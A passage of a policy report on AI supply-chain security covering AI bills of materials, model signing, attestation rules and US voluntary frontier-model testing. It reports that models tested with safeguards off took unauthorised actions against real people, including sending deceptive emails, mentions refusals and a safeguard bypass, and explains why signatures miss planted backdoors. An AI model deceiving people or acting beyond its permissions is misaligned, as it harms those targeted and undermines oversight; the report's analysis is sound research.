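Some buyers already require suppliers to know their components, though the rules predate the G7 list and don't mention AI. Friedman and Leiserson point to version 4.0 of the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components but does not prescribe a format. They also cite a 2023 US law that requires government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

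Proposals in the US Congress go further. In July 2025, Sara Friedman's *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill* (2025) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill included a requirement for an SBOM for AI. In June 2026, Representative Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed barring the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending certain contracts without an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep SBOMs for AI internally already, possibly in anticipation of such a rule.

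### Whether companies make, check and read the lists

SBOMs for AI are so new that most of the evidence concerns ordinary software. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were carrying out or planning an SBOM strategy. Practice seems to lag behind these plans. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) describes an earlier study in which only 46% of the projects that used an SBOM tool published the result. Adoption is rising, however, including among open-source projects on GitHub, according to *Beyond Compliance* (2026).

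There is even less sign that customers use the SBOMs they receive. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) measured how far software organisations had adopted a range of security tasks. Producing and delivering an SBOM was among the 11 least adopted, although it is becoming mandatory in the US. Interviews for the paper indicated that organisations were not yet using SBOMs from others, and that some people may see the work as a box to tick. The paper also cites Xia and colleagues, who found the same lack of use in 17 interviews and 65 survey responses from 15 countries and called for better tools.

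Accuracy is a problem too. Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular C/C++, Java and Python projects from GitHub in October 2024, and ran newer versions of the tools a year later, which gave them 55,444 SBOMs. The tools' average agreement about which packages a project contained was between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the language. They identified package licences correctly less than 20% of the time. The gaps persisted in the second round, and the newer versions' results often differed from those of earlier versions of the same tool.

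The share of dependencies that tools find depends heavily on the programming language. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), Syft and Trivy found 43.78% and 32.71% of the dependencies in JavaScript projects but 100% and 83.85% in Rust projects. The researchers could explain most of the differences, and some came from reasonable but incompatible design choices. A buyer who doesn't know about those choices would still draw the wrong conclusion from a missing entry. The measurements from October 2025 don't support CISA's July 2026 statement that the technology has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data.

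For AI, the best evidence on completeness comes from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). The study used a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit focused on software security, to generate an SBOM for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each SBOM's completeness out of 100, and the average was 54.31. That average overstates how complete the lists are, because 20 of the points go to basic fields that the tool fills in itself, such as a serial number. In the section on how a model works, what data it was trained on and where it fails, the average was 19.51%. About 73% of the lists named a licence, and 39% named any dataset. None recorded how autonomous the model was, although the tool has a field for it.

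These scores depend on what one tool could extract. Some of the missing information probably exists elsewhere, and may be in research papers that the tool did not read. The study also checked only whether an entry was present, not whether it was true. It covers only publicly shared models, whose developers probably disclose more than those who keep their weights private.

### Objections and replies

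A sceptic will first notice how much of the data is missing. CISA replies that buyers can still learn about both the software and its supplier from an explicit gap, and that they may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential data. This helps a buyer choose between suppliers, but it doesn't help the bank find out, after an attack, whether its chatbot's model was trained on a poisoned dataset.

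Trade secrets explain many of the gaps. Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as secret, so the most widely used models will often have the least complete entries. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record a "known unknown", hoping that the visible gap and pressure from customers will change the norm. They offer no example of a large developer that has changed its practice this way. Their alternative, asking a supplier to certify one specific fact, seems more realistic because the supplier can answer without publishing the whole list.

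Another worry is that a parts list could show attackers which known flaws to try. CISA's general rules let suppliers restrict who sees an SBOM, provided that authorised customers can still use it in their security tools. In the demand-side scheme, the inventory never leaves the company. The danger also varies by model. Erfan and colleagues built their lists entirely from public pages, so an attacker could do the same for any of those models. A detailed account of the filters that protect a bank's chatbot would be more useful to an attacker, so the vendor has good reason to show it only to the bank.

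The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read the lists. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and wants companies to connect it to vulnerability scanners. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft says the most routine uses of an SBOM for AI are risk management and incident response. CISA claims that companies with SBOMs respond to new vulnerabilities much faster than those without, but gives no figures. In May 2025, volunteers from CISA's SBOM community were still preparing *What do I do with an SBOM?* (D'Amico, Zalevsky and Mackey, 2025), a guide for people who receive one.

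### The closed drafting group and the open meetings

The G7 group's national experts made decisions by consensus in online and hybrid meetings. Italy's and Germany's agencies negotiated the text, according to *G7* (2026), a report by the French cyber agency ANSSI on the group's plenary in Paris on 27 May. Friedman and Leiserson complain that the list isn't based on community input. They credit the success of ordinary SBOMs to an open process that won over the software industry, security researchers and open-source developers.

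The group presented the list as a shared understanding that creates no new obligations, which probably helped eight parties with different laws agree. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI told French readers that such lists speed up the response to vulnerabilities and breaches.

By contrast, anyone could join CISA's meetings by sending an email, and the agency held an open call every week. A notice by the SBOM Community (2024) explains that CISA only provided the venue. Participants wrote the documents, which did not represent government policy, and CISA ruled any discussion of government policy out of scope. Participants could therefore describe what an SBOM for AI should do, but the meetings were not the place to ask the US government to require one.

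Volunteers set up a "tiger team", or small working group, on AI in June 2024. Its minutes, *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, list its leaders as Helen Oakley of the software company SAP, Raidman of Cybeats and Daniel Bardenstein of the security firm Manifest. Staff from Google, Microsoft, Red Hat, US government agencies and laboratories, and universities also attended. No one who gave an affiliation came from a consumer or civil rights group. Raidman and Bardenstein have both built tools that generate SBOMs for AI, so they stood to gain if buyers began to demand such SBOMs.

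The team based its argument on practical questions a company might ask, such as which of its models were trained on LAION-5B, a large public dataset of captioned images. Members put legal compliance first, followed by vulnerabilities and risk assessment. When Bardenstein spoke to CyberScoop about the G7 list, he used examples for a wider public, such as hospitals buying medical devices and carmakers putting AI in cars.

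The team's open process did not always settle questions. In February 2025 the team voted 13 to 4 for the name "AI SBOM", but the final draft that June was titled "SBOM for AI Use Cases". Attendance also fell, from 24 names in the minutes of one July 2024 meeting to between 6 and 11 at the August and September 2025 meetings.

In June 2025, Bardenstein said CISA would publish the team's report after a review (Livesay, 2025, *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA*). By August, the minutes recorded an "undefined timeline" for publication because the agency was waiting for new leadership. The team decided to move its next planned task, agreeing on ten minimum fields, to OWASP. The G7 experts began drafting their 50 elements the same month.

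## Signed evidence about AI models

The G7 list has a field for a digital signature, because a parts list is of little use to a buyer who can't tell who wrote it or whether someone has altered it. Developers can sign the model itself in the same way, and a few large companies do so voluntarily. For ordinary software, the US government introduced an attestation requirement in 2022 and dropped it in January 2026.

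### How a developer signs a model and a user checks it

Signing relies on the same hashes that identify files in a parts list. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a 64-character code. A file containing only the word "hello" has a code beginning 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes a single byte, and the code then begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

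A model usually consists of several files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing them as one unit, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. The process has six steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file, including the weights and configuration.
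2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.
4. The developer publishes the model, with the signature in a separate file.
5. The user's software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to the developer the user expects.
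6. It computes the hashes again from the files on the user's disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the whole check fail.

If an attacker changes one byte of the weights on a download site, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so step 6 fails. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest, so step 5 fails. The attacker can still sign the new manifest with a different key, which produces a valid signature with the wrong name attached.

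The user therefore has to know whose signature to expect. With Sigstore, a free signing service, a developer logs in through an identity provider and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a user checking a model by supplying the expected identity and provider. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions do the same for its Granite models, naming an IBM email address and IBM's login service. If a user copied the identity and provider from a fake download page, the fake model there would pass the check.

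NVIDIA instead uses a conventional certificate, which its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download from the company's own catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, though a user who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

### Choosing whom to believe

CoSAI, the industry coalition, wants developers to sign both a model's files and statements about the model. In its scheme, the user first decides which identities to trust, then checks the signature, and only then considers the statement. An organisation can write these decisions into a policy that its software enforces. The software could, for example, reject models trained on data from unapproved sources or stored in file formats that can run code.

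CoSAI also advises developers to sign a model at the end of training and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so if an employee tampered with a model between training and signing, the altered version would carry a genuine NVIDIA signature.

The coalition describes three maturity levels. In the case of the bank whose vendor fine-tuned somebody else's model, they would work like this:

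- **Level 1, file integrity.** The vendor checks the downloaded files against the developer's signature, as in steps 5 and 6 above.
- **Level 2, chains of lineage.** The vendor signs its fine-tuned version and links it to the developer's signature, which lets the bank trace the chatbot's model back to its origin.
- **Level 3, structured attestations tied to policy.** The signed record also covers how each firm developed the model, its properties and whether it complies with the relevant rules. The bank's software reads the record and applies the bank's policy automatically.

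The available tools mostly support the first level. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that the group was still discussing how to represent lineage and worried that a typical project might end up with more signature files than model files.

CoSAI overstates some of the benefits of signing. It says signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. A signature could just as easily help a claimant, because it proves that the developer released the faulty file.

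### Records that software can act on

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks the evidence for every model, dataset or software package before an organisation can use it for training, fine-tuning or deployment. They consider four threats: compromised software packages, malicious files on model-sharing sites, forged or missing records of origin, and models with backdoors. They assume that the gate works and keeps reliable logs, but not that every supplier signs its work.

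The gate reads two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of a training run. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, any code inside it, scan results, basic tests and the permissions it needs. The gate checks the signatures, scans the files, and allows, quarantines or blocks them, recording the reasons each time. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines it and lists fixes, such as repackaging it in a safer format. If the organisation has a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and the model tries to contact an outside server when loaded there, the gate blocks it.

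Tan and colleagues' four-page position paper gives a plan for testing this approach but no measurements of how well it works or how much overhead it adds. They would recreate a known attack on the software package PyTorch, run the gate on a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and give it models with planted backdoors. They would record the delay for each file, the number of files handled in parallel and the false alarms on clean files. They would count a step of an attack as covered if at least one of the gate's policies fires. A gate that flagged everything would get a perfect score on that measure, so the false alarms will matter as much as the coverage.

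*TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, defines a Trusted AI Bill of Materials made up of signed, versioned entries for datasets, training code, weights and the finished system, each linked to the entries it came from. If someone finds a flaw in a software library, the links show which trained models depended on it. Safronov and colleagues find that model cards, the descriptive pages developers publish with their models, prove nothing because developers write them without any check. They also find that SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software parts lists, lack cryptographic links between a model and its training data.

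Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX for their release claims and attach signatures, which meets part of that criticism without a new format. The TAIBOM comparison is also a list of features that the designers drew up for their own system. They report no measurements and have not yet solved the problem of signing very large datasets. Hashing petabytes of text is slow, so they suggest signing hashes of a sample. If a developer hashed 1% of the blocks, an attacker who later altered one block would have a 99% chance of going undetected.

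### An honest developer signs a poisoned model

Suppose a developer's training data contains enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, like those Souly and colleagues tested. Without knowing this, the developer trains and publishes the model, signing everything correctly. The vendor then runs every check described so far.

| Check | What the vendor sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File signature (CoSAI level 1) | Every hash matches the developer's manifest | Pass |
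| Lineage (level 2) | The model comes from the dataset the developer named | Pass |
| Signed test scores (level 3) | Normal scores, because the trigger phrase isn't in the tests | Pass |
| Tan and colleagues' gate | Safe format, valid signature, no hidden code | Allow |
| TAIBOM | Data, code and weights unchanged since signing | Pass |

Every statement in the signed record is true. The developer did use that dataset, and nobody altered it after the developer signed it. Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoning as a use of TAIBOM, but their method detects changes made after signing. They acknowledge that "trusted" in their system doesn't mean "secure". Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

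The same thing has happened with ordinary software. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted code into an update while SolarWinds was building it, and the company then signed the update itself. CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is more like the poisoned model, because customers who checked the signature were installing exactly what SolarWinds had released.

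Signed records become more useful after someone discovers the poisoning. If the developer had recorded the dataset's hash, the vendor could find out within minutes whether its model was affected. But the signature on the poisoned model would still be valid. TAIBOM has no procedure yet for recalling a component, so each user would have to learn of the poisoning and change its own policy.

### Who signs, and which files people run

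Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, and it says it is the first major model hub to do so. Its announcement shows the "signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The badge indicates that the copy came from NVIDIA, but the user has to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's original.

IBM and Cohere, which develops models for businesses, have also adopted signing, according to the OpenSSF report. IBM's instructions call signing experimental, while its *Granite* page advertises the models as cryptographically signed. Google has tried signing with Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets, and an OpenSSF case study presents the experiment as a blueprint for other hubs.

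People who run a model on their own computer usually download a compressed copy that someone else has made by storing the weights with less precision (quantisation), so many of them never run the file that the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in one popular format for such copies, to see whether an outsider could use the recorded information to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Of the 198 repositories that contained suitable files, none recorded enough to meet the paper's standard.

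That result is partly due to their test, which required a record of the software environment used for the conversion, although the format has no field for one. In a smaller trial, they tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that named their software version and published their inputs. They could recreate one file with only the published information, and seven on ordinary PC processors once they added a compiler setting and the publisher's exact choice of precision for each part of the model. For a copy of an IBM Granite model, 263 of 363 parts matched at first, and all 363 did once they knew the publisher's choices.

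The people who convert models could close most of this gap by publishing a signed record of everything they used, as Liu and Tsai recommend, so that anyone can repeat the work. Signing only the compressed file wouldn't help much, since a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and then sign the result. Even a perfect record wouldn't protect the vendor from the poisoned model described above, because repeating an honest conversion of that model reproduces its backdoor.

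### The US rule that made software suppliers attest

SolarWinds also led to the best-known attempt to make attestation compulsory. President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed it with a memorandum, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). Before using a supplier's software, federal agencies had to obtain a statement from the supplier attesting that it followed secure development practices drawn from NIST's guidance.

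This kind of attestation was a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, and it involved no cryptography. The company could face legal claims if the statement was false. A supplier that couldn't attest to some practice had to say so, explain how it was limiting the risk and draw up a plan to fix the problem. The agency could then accept the product. An approved outside assessor could also vouch for the supplier, and agencies could require this for critical software.

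The memorandum gave agencies a year to collect statements for all the software it covered. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) page, the common form appeared on 11 March 2024, six months after that deadline. An early draft of the form required suppliers to notify every affected agency if a statement stopped being true. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, companies objected that they often don't know which agencies use their software, and CISA limited the duty to agencies that had received the form.

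On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the rule requiring the common form for secure software attestation. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the rule "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware. They may still use the form, and may write contracts that require a software bill of materials on request. For cloud services, OMB says such contracts should ask for a list of what is running in the live system (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

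Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies kept asking their own questions in addition to the form, and that some wanted statements about products long out of support. Two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the withdrawal. But SAFECode, another industry body, had never found the attestation especially burdensome. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, its executive director, Lipner, complained mainly that the form covered too few of NIST's practices.

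CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo* reports that Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, cited an official estimate that the form took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the complaints about burden, unless companies worried more about what they were signing than about the paperwork. James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that fear of liability was the real burden. If so, the rule was having some of its intended effect, since a company that hesitates to sign has a reason to look at its own practices first. Neither side produced evidence on whether federal software had become more secure.

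### What the rule suggests for AI

A legal attestation can cover things that a cryptographic check can't, such as a developer's claim that it screened its training data for poisoning. If an executive signed that claim and a court could punish a false statement, the bank would have more reason to believe it. A cryptographic signature could still tie the claim to a particular version of the model.

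Questions about an AI model would have to go to someone who can answer them. Agencies that asked about obsolete products didn't get the answers they needed, and a vendor can't attest to the training data of a model that another company built. An AI rule would probably have to cover the original developer, which may have no contract with the government.

One form for all buyers also seems better than many. Schwartz and the Information Technology Industry Council both criticized the old rule, but they also warned that separate demands from each agency could cost companies more. A two-page memorandum was enough to cancel that rule. A law like the one Friedman and Leiserson later drafted for AI parts lists would be harder to undo.

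### How industry coalitions make the case

The industry groups behind model signing mostly address companies and mention regulation as something to prepare for. In a blog post, CoSAI (2025) promises business leaders easier compliance and faster deployment. OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts the coalition, says in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) that the only question left is how quickly organisations can adopt signing. In its paper, CoSAI expects regulators to ask for more proof over time and suggests that companies could generate regulatory reports directly from signed records.

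Policymakers might like that offer because it implies they can demand evidence without imposing much cost. But the coalition gives no figures for the cost, and a report made from signed records is only as accurate as the statements in them. Neither the paper nor the blog post calls for governments to require signing. Under CoSAI's scheme, each user decides whom to trust, which leaves regulators without an obvious role.

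CoSAI's recommendation of a format isn't independent either. It advises everyone to use OpenSSF's, and Mihai Maruseac of Google, an editor of CoSAI's paper, also chairs the OpenSSF project that develops that format. The overlap is less troubling than it would be for a commercial product, because the format is open and free.

In its blog post, CoSAI predicts that signing will become as essential to AI as SSL certificates are to the web. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a limit to what signing can show. A web certificate shows that a visitor has reached the site named in the address bar, and fraudulent sites can have one too. Certificates spread partly because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked them. Model hubs could put similar pressure on developers by flagging unsigned models, but at the start of 2026 OpenSSF still listed integration with more hubs among its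 future plans.

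## Voluntary government testing in the United States

The US government asks developers of the most capable AI models to let its own experts test those models, often before release. No federal law requires developers to agree, but five of the largest have done so. By contrast, the attestation rule that the government dropped in January 2026 relied on software suppliers to describe their own practices.

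### What the five developers agreed to

The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

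The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with some or all safeguards removed. With safeguards on, testers might see only refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group on AI and national security, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

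Developers can use the findings to improve their products, and officials use them to follow what AI can do. The public usually doesn't see them. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Developers may also ignore a finding, because nobody at the companies or in government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

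Besides testing for hacking, CAISI worked with the company Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

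Testing a model without its safeguards also carries risks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, gave models internet access and turned off key safeguards for a hacking evaluation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA later issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). One is to confirm that an AI agent is contained before letting it resume work.

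### A published evaluation: Kimi K3

The reports that CAISI published in 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show how it tests models, though all three models are Chinese and the five agreements don't cover them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and shortly before its weights were due to become downloadable.

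The two institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and tries to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

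| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The institutes call these results preliminary. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. The simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route built in for the attacker. The one complete attack therefore shows that Kimi K3 can break through a small, weakly defended network once it has been given access, but it is poor evidence of what would happen at a well-defended bank.

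The testers disabled the safeguards on the US models, but Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards in place. For misuse risk, this may matter more than the gap in scores, because an attacker could use Kimi K3 without first bypassing its safeguards.

An earlier report, CAISI (2026), shows why outside testing is useful. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about level with US models released two months earlier. Using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them not public, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

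### How Mythos Preview changed the debate

The Trump administration had tried to keep AI regulation to a minimum. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the news "set off alarm bells" in Silicon Valley and Washington. Officials probably found the warning harder to dismiss because Anthropic was holding back its own product.

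By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before they were released. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

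Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. He signed an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June. The review period was up to 30 days, rather than the 90 days in earlier reports, and release did not depend on the government's findings (Developments Today's *Washington wants an earlier look at advanced AI*).

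### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify a score or define the term. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

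The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing would count as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, who may receive it before the public does, although many reports describe them as a period before public release. The aim is to give defenders a head start. Under another section, officials might help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models. A small bank could then look for security flaws in its own systems before criminals had an equally capable tool.

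Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause restricts only what officials can do under that section, and another clause leaves the existing legal powers of government departments intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

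### The June restrictions on two Anthropic models

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It also said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping it test the safeguards before launch. If so, voluntary testing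 did not protect the company from a sudden government directive.

The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

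CAISI apparently had little say in any of this. According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the ban, and the agency's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, but the outcome depended mostly on rivalry among the president's advisers. In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and three other Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked which legal powers it was using, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated weakness from an unacceptable danger.

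### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

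Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

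During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the framework would limit a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier governance proposals did not address. Internal use can be dangerous, since an unreleased model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

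### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not on the list of signatories in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

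1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't access other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

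The accord sets no penalties or deadlines, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to discuss best practices, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

The endorsement of outside evaluators was a real change for the administration. According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), officials had distrusted many of them because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. The endorsement changed less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to use independent evaluators.

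The accord also moves the main responsibility for checking from the government to the companies. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Government testers don't depend on developers for income, but under the present agreements they still need developers to give them access.

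### The arguments for a voluntary scheme

Supporters of the voluntary approach can cite its speed. NIST says it drafted CAISI's agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, and officials wrote the August framework in two months. Congress could hardly have passed a law and set up a regulator in that time. But quick arrangements are also easy to change, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

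A stronger argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages developers to cooperate. They give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and they might share less with an agency that could use the results to ban a product. Still, Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process. At least one major developer therefore doesn't think compulsion would end cooperation.

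The administration's main argument is competition with China. In the order, Trump linked US leadership in AI to his refusal to burden companies with regulation. The Democratic senators accept the goal of US leadership but think his methods work against it, because customers who can't predict whether a US model will remain available may choose a Chinese one. They say that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June ban, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to respond to a break-in because US models refused to help. The share price might have risen for other reasons, and the refusals came from the companies' safeguards, not a government order. The senators suggest, but don't show, that companies make their models too cautious because they fear the government.

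The framework also doesn't deal directly with Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. This gap may grow, since CAISI (2026) judged the hacking ability of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to that of an Anthropic model from February. CAISI can test such a model once it is available, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then people may already have downloaded copies that nobody can recall.

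### Secret rules, easy refusals and a small budget

The secrecy of the rules has drawn complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to the companies can't work. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute feared a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers and those with open models worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval.

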